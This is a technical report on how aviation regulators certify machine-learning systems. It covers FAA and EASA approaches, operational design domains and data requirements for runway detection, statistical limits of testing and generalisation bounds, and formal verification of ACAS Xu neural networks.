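The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed model, such as its expected error, and show that the model meets them.

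Two teams can follow the same process and produce models of very different quality. TaxiNet, for example, improved greatly after retraining on more varied images. Detecting such a difference requires testing the model, because a record that the team had selected and reviewed its data would not show it.

SAE International and EUROCAE reply that the draft is itself performance-based, since system requirements guide performance, data quality and process. They also say that a deployed model is software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This division seems too simple for a detector that everyone expects to miss some aircraft. Its requirements have to state how many misses are acceptable and in which conditions.

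Testing the finished model also has limits, because more severe failures require more test hours. The guideline for a minor failure condition is less than one failure in 1,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 representative hours without a failure. For a major condition, the guideline is less than one in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 hours to show. One hundred light aircraft that each fly 200 hours a year would need 15 years to collect that many. Simulation can supply hours faster, but only if it reproduces the conditions that cause errors.

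The FAA's emphasis on testing the finished model therefore works best for the low-criticality functions the agency has started with. At level C, these tests are less likely to reveal every important error, so developers also need to follow a disciplined process.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

Collins began its project with a white paper for the FAA. The paper described the network and its operating conditions, explained how engineers had collected the data and trained the model, and presented test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA used this material to work out which evidence could replace the parts of a conventional software case that do not suit a neural network.

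They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the issue paper sets out a means of compliance for the cruise-level network and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

The agreement was an important first step but not an approval of every product that uses the network. Collins still has to produce the agreed evidence for each piece of equipment, and installing that equipment in an aircraft requires separate approval.

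The agreement took more than a year, even though the case was unusually easy because the pilot can ignore the recommendation and engineers can check it against a conventional algorithm. The FAA also did not have to decide how a network could meet the objectives for low-level requirements, because those objectives apply at level C but not at level D.

### Daedalean and Avidyne's traffic detector

The Swiss company Daedalean and the US avionics maker Avidyne chose a harder problem with PilotEye, which uses cameras and a neural network to detect, track and classify aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. Conventional traffic displays miss aircraft that do not transmit their position, such as some gliders, but PilotEye can find them. No existing algorithm gives the right answer for every image, so the developers need labelled images and flight tests.

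Daedalean helped develop the European approach before seeking approval. EASA and Daedalean ran two joint research projects on assurance for neural networks, which produced a first report in March 2020 and continued until May 2021. According to *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's own account in Future Transport News, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the result at the same time.

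The expected approval date then moved repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was aiming for FAA approval that year. Warwick's later article, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, said approval was expected by early 2025.

By June 2025, the date had moved to the end of that year. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the companies were seeking level C for PilotEye and for a helicopter version. Three and a half years after the application, regulators had completed two of the four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and the final evidence. The two that usually examine the test results were still to come.

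PilotEye's approval remains unconfirmed. The US pilots' association AOPA described it as still undergoing certification by both regulators, and Soudain's date of early 2026 for a traffic detector was only a forecast. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) included PilotEye in a September survey of AI products for light aircraft, but that does not establish that a regulator had approved it. A buyer or investigator should check the FAA's or EASA's register of supplemental type certificates rather than rely on a company's description of its system as "certifiable".

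The traffic detector might not be the first AI system approved in Europe. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to first approve a system that warns crews about running off the end of a runway.

The two cases suggest that a camera function at level C takes much longer to certify than a level D aid with a known right answer. They don't show how much of the delay came from the neural network, because new cameras, a small company and two regulators could each have slowed the project even with conventional software.

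### The route for offline tools

Type certification covers an aircraft's design, so it usually doesn't apply to a model that an airline runs on office computers. The regulator instead approves the organisation that uses the model, such as an airline, a maintenance company or a training school. The organisation manages the risk through its safety management system, its formal process for identifying hazards, controlling changes and checking results.

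An airline that wanted to use the overnight engine-ranking model would treat it as a change to its maintenance work and record the hazards, including the model ranking a faulty engine too low. It might run the model alongside the existing process for six months and give a named manager the authority to withdraw it. An inspector could then check whether the airline had managed the change properly, without carrying out the network assessment that an aircraft project would need.

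This route is faster and easier to adapt, but it depends on the organisation's competence. An airline with deep knowledge of engines may know little about data leakage, and if it buys the model from a supplier, it may not have access to the training data. The organisation may therefore need outside experts even when the regulator does not require a technical audit. It also still has to consider whether the tool needs qualification.

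Even when a model runs only on the ground, some of its results need outside approval, and the route depends on what they change. If the airline wants to extend an interval in its approved maintenance programme, it has to follow the approval process for that programme. Data loaded into an aircraft, such as the engine model's warning limits, need approval with the aircraft system.

EASA treats these tools as a separate line of work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools beside rulemaking and the third concept paper in the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027. The programme for EASA's 2025 conference included a panel on AI tools in approved organisations and a Lufthansa Group presentation on a language model that helps with troubleshooting. Lufthansa was investigating the assistant with EASA, so operators are working on such tools before settled rules exist for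 them.

The 2026 changes to EU law could affect this route more than the cockpit. They cover aircrew, air operations and aerodromes, where much of the regulation concerns organisations. A tool would still have to count as a safety component, and it is not obvious when an airline's analysis software does. A speaker in Halldale's article warned training organisations that the AI Act required staff to have sufficient AI literacy. Since July, organisations have only had to take measures to support that literacy, not guarantee a particular level.

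Design organisations can also use AI offline and check each output before it enters their evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) divided the structural analysis of a wing spar into 17 units of work and set the acceptance rules beforehand. An AI-written program for the spar's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but some lacked the required evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer, so engineers had to judge them. This was a single demonstration run by the author, who did not seek certification. It shows how an organisation can accept one AI output but not automatically accept the next result in the same project. Such a review would take too long for a controller that must act within seconds.

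### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach standards-first and the American approach applications-first. EASA began with definitions and objectives available to all applicants, while the FAA began with individual projects and intends to generalise from them.

The main argument for setting standards first is predictability. A company may spend years collecting and labelling images, then have to repeat much of that work if a regulator asks for a separate test set or more night flights. Published objectives reduce this risk and give small companies without close contacts at the regulator a fairer chance. A common standard can also let an applicant prepare one body of evidence for several countries, as DO-178C does for software.

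Those who would certify individual applications before writing a standard reply that nobody yet knows which evidence best reveals a model's errors. A standard written too early could require a lot of paperwork and still miss the important failures. Certifying a function whose failure would be harmless lets the regulator try different kinds of evidence on a real product. This approach has produced results, while the joint standard is still unfinished after seven years.

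However, the rest of the industry learns little from private agreements, and handling an easy case may not prepare a regulator for a hard one. The makers of a traffic detector, for example, need evidence about image collection, labelling and rare conditions, which the Collins project hardly tested.

The disagreement is narrower than the two labels suggest. EASA wrote its special condition in response to real projects and wants the joint standard to draw on other projects. The FAA's roadmap lists reliance on industry standards as a principle. In June 2026, the two agencies also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

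For a level D function with a known right answer, an early agreement with the FAA seems the quicker way to learn. A common standard would help a level C camera system more, because its data are so expensive to replace. An applicant who needs both approvals cannot wait for the debate to end. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise building modular models that can satisfy the stricter regulator on each point. Before the first flight, the developer should show both agencies the data collection plan, while a request for more night images or a separate test set is still cheap to meet.

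## Specifying the operating conditions and testing the model

Engineers can't plan data collection until they know the model's operational design domain (ODD), meaning where and when it has to work. In a typical camera-based landing aid, for example, a camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the runway ahead, a neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Researchers from Airbus, the French aerospace centre ONERA and other organisations have released an open image dataset for this task, called Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD).

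### Writing the ODD as measurable parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) proposes that aviation describe an operational design domain (ODD) starting from the parameters of the data. Developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios instead, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the data-based approach to landing with six numbers, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation.

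| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 0.15 to 5.6 km) | Distance to the aiming point, 300 m beyond the start of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | Steepness of the line down to the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | 4° left to 4° right | Offset from the centreline, measured at the aiming point |
| Yaw | 10° left to 10° right | Heading relative to the runway |
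| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | Nose angle |
| Roll | 10° left to 10° right | Bank angle |

Each limit excludes some real landings. For example, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s in a 15 m/s crosswind has to point about 12° into the wind to stay on the centreline, so this ODD would rule out the approach. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 24° of yaw far from the runway and 18.5° close to it. Cappi's team also recommends adding realistic scenarios, such as crosswind landings, because a list of ranges doesn't show which values occur together.

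The ODD has to cover light and weather as well as geometry. Cappi's team requires a fully visible runway with standard threshold stripes, in clear daylight. They included the daylight condition because the software that generated the images could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Narrowing the ODD to fit the data is legitimate, but the same limit must then apply in flight, so pilots could not rely on the aid at dusk. The first LARD images also covered only airports with one runway, although Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic.

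The crew or another system must be able to tell, without using the model, whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a pilot can check "reported visibility of at least 8 km" before starting the approach, but "good visibility" is too vague to check.

### Turning the ODD into data requirements

The draft joint standard asks developers to derive data quality requirements from the ODD. Cappi and colleagues use four kinds, shown here with illustrative requirements for the landing aid:

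- **Source suitability:** the network's errors on synthetic images are within one pixel, on average, of its errors on real images of the same approaches.
- **Completeness:** every runway has at least ten images in each of three distance bands.
- **Representativeness:** if 8% of real approaches have a strong crosswind, so do 8% of the test approaches.
- **Accuracy:** each labelled corner is within one pixel of the true corner.

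Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose the ODD includes night, 5% of landings happen at night, and the model fails on 1% of day images and 10% of night images. A representative set of 1,000 images contains only 50 from night, too few to study the problem. A set with equal numbers of day and night images contains enough, but its overall failure rate is 5.5%, when the rate in service would be 1.45%. The developer can collect the extra night images, report the day and night failure rates separately, and weight them by the share of landings in each condition to estimate the overall rate.

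Engineers also need to check every image against the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) checked the original LARD training set against a landing cone defined in the same way and found only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) inside the cone. The other images may still help with training, but they don't count as coverage of the ODD.

Training on images from just outside the ODD can help a detector find runways there. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside their ODD and another that also included runways up to twice the normal limits. Of 8,178 runways in that outer band, the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808. The broader training lowered the score on the strict ODD test from 0.70 to 0.63, largely because that test counts detections in the outer band as false alarms. A developer therefore has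 to decide whether the detector should report or reject runways just past the boundary.

### Keeping near-identical images apart

If a camera takes ten images a second, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s moves 7 m between images. From 3 km away, this makes the runway look about 0.2% larger. Splitting such images randomly between training and test sets would cause the leakage described earlier.

Splitting a video into blocks, as Brat's group at NASA did, keeps the most similar frames together, but the same runway still appears in both the training and test sets. Splitting by airport prevents this. Bougacha's team put about half its airports in each set. Splitting by flight as well keeps together images that share the same day's light, weather and dirt on the lens. If one flight visited both a training airport and a test airport, the developer should leave out the images from one of the two approaches.

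The images used for tuning also need to come from separate airports. Otherwise, engineers may choose the model version that has best memorized the runways in its training data and discover this only in the final test.

### Checking labels and rare combinations

A label error of a few metres can correspond to a much larger error in estimated distance. In the LARD 2.0 images, a runway 45 m wide is about 13 pixels across from 3 km away, so one pixel covers 3.4 m. Software that judged distance from this width alone would be wrong by more than 200 m if the width were off by one pixel.

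Bougacha's team started from a public database of runway corners, whose positions were typically wrong by a few metres. The errors differed between image sources because each source aligns its images with the ground slightly differently. The team took a picture from directly above each runway end, reviewed the pictures by hand, located the corners with a separate detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images, and calculated new coordinates for every source. The detector is itself a model, so a certification project would have to check its output or consider whether it needs tool qualification.

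*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling real photographs automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and warns that the labels can be wrong if the camera is miscalibrated or a cloud hides the runway. A person should check a random sample of labels, plus every image where the model's output differs greatly from the label.

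Developers also need to record the images they reject. Bougacha's team planned about 150,000 images, 30,000 from each of five sources, but kept only about 110,000. Some of the rejected images had viewpoints inside hills or below the ground. If a developer simply deletes such images, airports in mountains may end up with fewer images than airports on plains, even though the plan treated them equally.

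Covering every combination of conditions is impractical. If an engineer divides each of the six landing parameters into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the number of images in the original training set. Adding four kinds of light and three of weather raises this to 187,500. Pairs are much easier to cover. The six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations, for 375 in total. Because each image covers one combination from every pair, 12,212 evenly spread images would put almost 500 in each combination. A developer can require coverage of every pair, then add larger combinations that pilots or the hazard analysis identify as dangerous, such as low sun, a wet runway and a strong crosswind.

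### The FAA's six model characteristics

Good data don't guarantee a good model, so the FAA wants measurable requirements for the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the six characteristics the agency expects these requirements to cover. The requirements below are examples.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Sample requirement for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | The average corner error on the development images is at most 2 pixels |
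| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | With no runway in view, the aid displays a position for at most 1 image in 1,000 |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | At new airports, 95% of sideways position estimates made 1 km from the runway are within 5 m |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The true position lies within the aid's stated 95% range on at least 95% of test approaches |
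| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | A 10% change in brightness moves no corner by more than 1 pixel |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the development data | Every pair of parameter bands has at least 100 images from at least 20 airports |

"Precision" has a different meaning here from its usual one in machine learning, where it is the share of detections that are correct.

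A network's precision on its training images can differ greatly from its expected error on new ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a network that locates runway corners had an average error of 1.6 pixels on training images and 4.4 pixels on test images. A second network with the same design, but no pretraining on general photographs, had errors of 1.7 and 7.4 pixels. A requirement for precision on the training images alone would hardly distinguish the two networks.

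### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation is how well a model performs on data from its ODD that it was not trained on. EASA's 2024 concept paper asks developers for quantified bounds on it. A bound is an upper limit on the true error rate, with a stated chance of being wrong. One of the simplest is

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(M/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of independent examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and M is the number of models among which the developer could have chosen using those examples. An error here means a wrong answer on an image, so both error rates lie between 0 and 1.

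Suppose a developer tests one finished model on 10,000 independent images and finds an error rate of 1%. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012, so the true rate is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence. If the developer used the same images to pick the best of 100 models, M is 100 and the limit rises to 2.9%. The developer should therefore leave the test set untouched until the end of development.

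If the developer wants a guarantee from the training data, without a separate test, M must be the number of all models that training could have produced. A small network with 2,500 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 10,000 images, the added term is 0.83, which makes the guarantee almost useless. About 69 million examples would reduce the term to 0.01. That may be feasible for a network that imitates a collision-avoidance table, because software can generate the examples from the table.

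For a network with 10 million weights, the added term is 53, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 277 billion images. The bound is so loose because it has to hold even for a version of the network that has memorised the training images and fails on everything else, although training rarely produces one. More refined bounds use information about the trained weights or the training method, and researchers have tested some of them on aviation models.

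### What EASA's MLEAP project tested

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. In May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarised tests on three applications:

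- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong;
- finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy;
- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which a network has to reproduce a set of tables.

The generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The project also warned that some measures based on the size of a network's weights can give worse scores to networks that generalise better. It recommended supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors. A developer of a camera system therefore can't expect to meet EASA's objective with bounds alone.

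The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed more than 80 sources. None of the tools it tried could isolate even a few of those factors, and all needed expert interpretation. Methods for tables and images gave encouraging results, but those for speech did not. The team also tested two ways of handling unbalanced data for the collision-avoidance network, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

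Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs are noisy, slightly changed or abnormal. The researchers found that existing methods can mostly check it only around particular inputs. Statistical tests are the easiest to apply but can't cover every possible image. Mathematical proof gives stronger results but is hard to scale to large networks. The researchers suggest that field trials and expert judgement, which give less confidence, may suit functions of low criticality. Numalis has a commercial interest in mathematical analysis, but the report openly describes the limits of that approach.

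Galibert and colleagues also question what 95% accuracy means when no one knows how the 5% of errors are distributed. In damage detection, a model that misses a random 5% of shallow dents is very different from one that misses every lightning strike on one type of paint.

### How many hours a test needs

The earlier figures of 3,000 and 300,000 representative hours, for minor and major failure conditions, come from a simple formula. If failures happen at an average rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs this chance to be 5%, which gives

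T = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3/p

The table compares the required time with the output of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier hours were spent testing a different model.

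Long before neural networks were used in aircraft, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, on average.

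They also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Running several independently written versions does not avoid the problem either, because showing that the versions fail independently would take a similar amount of testing.

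Even simulation is too slow to test for the most severe failures. A thousand computers, each running at ten times real speed, would need 34 years to simulate 3 billion hours.

### Why runs of errors matter most

Engineers often measure a network's error rate per image, whereas safety targets are per flight hour. A network that makes ten estimates a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one in 100,000 is wrong, it makes 0.36 errors an hour, or about one every three hours. If every error counts as a failure, that hourly rate is far above the guideline for even a minor failure condition.

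As with the taxiing network, a single wrong estimate usually does little harm, and software that combines estimates over time can ignore a brief jump. Suppose it takes ten wrong estimates in a row, or one second of errors, to mislead the landing aid. If errors were independent, the chance of such a run starting at any given image would be 10⁻⁵⁰, so it would essentially never happen.

The network's errors on camera images are rarely independent, however. Glare that causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next. If the same errors come in ten-second runs of 100 images, a run will occur about every 280 hours. A developer therefore has to measure how long runs last as well as how many images the network gets wrong.

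Correlation between images also reduces the effective size of a test set. An approach from 6 km to 280 m takes about 82 seconds at 70 m/s and produces about 820 images, so a million images represent only about 1,200 approaches. If the aid handled all of them correctly, the 3/p rule would support a failure rate below about 1 in 400 approaches. Treating the images as independent would wrongly support a rate below 3 in a million images. If all the approaches were to the same dozen runways, even the 1 in 400 figure would apply only to those runways.

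The same correction applies to generalisation bounds. If 10,000 images came from 50 flights and the images from each flight were almost identical, n would be closer to 50, and the term the bound adds for a single finished model would rise from 1.2 to 17 percentage points.

### From simulation to real flight

Developers need synthetic images because real ones are expensive and some conditions are dangerous to fly in. It is hard to judge by eye whether the synthetic images are realistic enough, because that depends on how the model responds to them.

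Chigot and colleagues from Airbus and the University of Toulouse compared real and synthetic images for training runway detectors. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and generated 10,000 synthetic ones in the X-Plane 12 flight simulator, half of them at night. They tested each detector on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight other airports. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes.

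| Training images | Score on real day images | Score on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with extra training to make the network treat real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training on synthetic night images almost tripled the score at night, which is strong evidence that they are useful. The best detector still scored 24 points lower at night than by day, and the researchers needed real night images to measure this. The small differences between the last two rows mean little, because images from one airport resemble each other and the test covered only eight airports.

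A model that performs well on images from one simulator may perform poorly on images from another. Bougacha's team trained detectors on images from two flight simulators and three collections of satellite or aerial pictures. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. All the test images were synthetic, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform in flight.

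In daylight, Chigot's detector trained on X-Plane images performed nearly as well as the one trained on real images, whereas Bougacha's transferred badly to real images. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their network benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. Because results vary like this, developers have to measure the performance gap between simulated and real images for their own camera, simulator and network.

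One way to check the simulator is to fly a set of real approaches and recreate each one with the same position, time and weather. If the average corner error is 2 pixels in both, simulated approaches provide useful evidence for similar conditions. If the error is 2 pixels in the simulator and 6 in flight, simulated hours can't count towards the 3/p total. Engineers can still use the simulator to look for failures, as Fremont's team did with the taxiing network, because a weakness found there is worth checking on a real aircraft.

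### Looking inside a landing network

A model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network for detecting aircraft that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor mount has a similar triangular shape. A test set without traffic cones would not have revealed the problem.

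Cappi and colleagues suggest listing what a runway detector should and should not rely on. The runway's outline and main markings are essential. Tyre marks or a control tower may help, but the detector must work without them. The colour of the surrounding grass should make no difference. However, it is difficult to find out which features a trained network actually uses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* tries to measure this. The paper's network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. An algorithm then breaks these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, with at most eight active in any patch.

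They then sorted the patterns into content and style by comparing how often each appeared in four of the LARD 2.0 image sources. Patterns that appeared about equally often in all four counted as content, since they probably reflected something common to all runway scenes, such as an edge or a threshold marking. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources, such as a particular colour palette, counted as style. They split the patterns at the median, so half fell into each group.

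Finally, the researchers estimated how much each pattern contributed to the predicted corners. Content patterns accounted for an average of 82% (± 5 percentage points) of the total over five training runs, well above the 50% that an even spread would give. The sample patterns they inspected showed runway edges and markings. But the other 18% came from features specific to an image source, which is too much for a reviewer to ignore.

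The measure also did not distinguish the more accurate network from the less accurate one, so a high share of content is not evidence of accuracy. The version not pretrained on photographs scored 80%, practically the same as the pretrained version, although its average test error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4.

The definition of content has a further problem, which is that a feature can be common to all four sources and still be irrelevant to landing. The researchers give the example of clear skies, which the method would wrongly count as content if every source had them. They also did not remove individual patterns to see whether the predictions changed, and they studied only one task and one type of network.

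The researchers also used the patterns to check whether an image contains a runway at all. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, the check ranked a random image with a runway above a random image without one in about 96% of comparisons. The images without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners, and these are probably easier to classify than images of a runway half hidden by fog.

For now, this kind of analysis is most useful for finding suspicious features to test directly. If a pattern responds to brown grass, an engineer can recolour the grass in the test images and measure how far the predicted corners move.

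### Testing an offline model

Developers can often test an offline model on past cases with known outcomes. For the overnight engine-ranking model, an engineer could hide all records after 1 January 2025, have the model rank the engines, and compare the ranking with the faults that mechanics found over the next six months. The split should be by engine and date, because successive flights of one engine are as alike as successive images of one runway. The ODD still needs limits, but on things like engine types, sensor versions and the airline's maintenance practices.

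Past records don't show whether a worn bearing would have failed if mechanics hadn't replaced it as a precaution. An engine that the model ranked as dangerous may therefore look like a false alarm even though the mechanics prevented a failure.

People can also recheck the results. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) describes using machine learning to group past safety reports and find early warning signs. An analyst can read the reports in a group and check whether they describe the same problem. An inspector can also re-examine photographs in which a damage detector found no damage.

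The test sample has to match the question. To find out how often a model misses damage, photographs of known damage are more useful than random photographs that the model cleared. If the model detects all of 60 independent examples of damage, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. If an inspector instead checks 300 random cleared photographs and finds no damage, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared photographs show damage. But if only 1% of all photographs show damage, a model that cleared everything would produce the same result about one time in 20.

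Butler and Finelli found that part of their argument doesn't always apply to slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time before the first failure in their example falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. They excluded such systems from their conclusion because these systems don't run in real time.

An airline would still run out of past cases to test before it ran out of computing time. Ten years of nightly rankings provide 3,650 tests. If every ranking was acceptable, that is enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,200 nights. This may be enough for a tool that only adds inspections, but it would be weak evidence for cancelling scheduled ones, especially if the airline has since bought new engines or changed its sensors.

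## Proving properties of a neural network in a control loop

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. An engineer describes the set, such as "an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 2,000 feet away", and an output the network must never produce for it, such as "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches the set for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the engineer can run this counterexample through the network. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole set. The verifier may also run out of time without an answer.

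### Bounding a small network

Verification works best on networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. Each unit receives a number between −1 and 1 and outputs a number between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. Because that range extends above 1.5, it doesn't prove that y stays within the limit.

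The property is nevertheless true. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds miss this because they record a separate range for each unit and lose the connection between them. A verifier can restore the connection by splitting the problem into cases:

| Case | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x is zero or more | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
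| x is zero or less | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Both cases stay below 1.5, which completes the proof. If x could only lie between 0.2 and 1, the second unit would always output zero, and plain intervals would give the exact answer without a split.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because each uncertain unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

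Tighter bounds reduce the need for splits. Many modern verifiers bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the example, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. Researchers compressed its table of more than 2 GB into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores the same five instructions as HCAS, using the same distance, angles and speeds as inputs, but the speeds can vary. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

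Katz's team checked ten properties of these early prototypes with a solver called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into cases only after five repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

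| Property | Networks | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unanswered | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
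| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unanswered | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

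Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and left five unanswered. The answers took about ten days of computing.

Only some of the counterexamples revealed faults. The 35 networks that broke property 2 tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which simulations had also revealed. The researchers planned to retrain that network. An engineer therefore has to review each counterexample before deciding whether to correct the network or the property.

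### What current verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had averaged almost an hour and a half per answer. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since the three verifiers all ran on machines with graphics processors.

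| Networks in the 2026 competition | Size (parameters) | Cases settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers of small images, with cases chosen to be difficult | Not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled every case for the largest network, although some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change. It settled far fewer cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose arithmetic is harder to bound. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to reveal a false proof.

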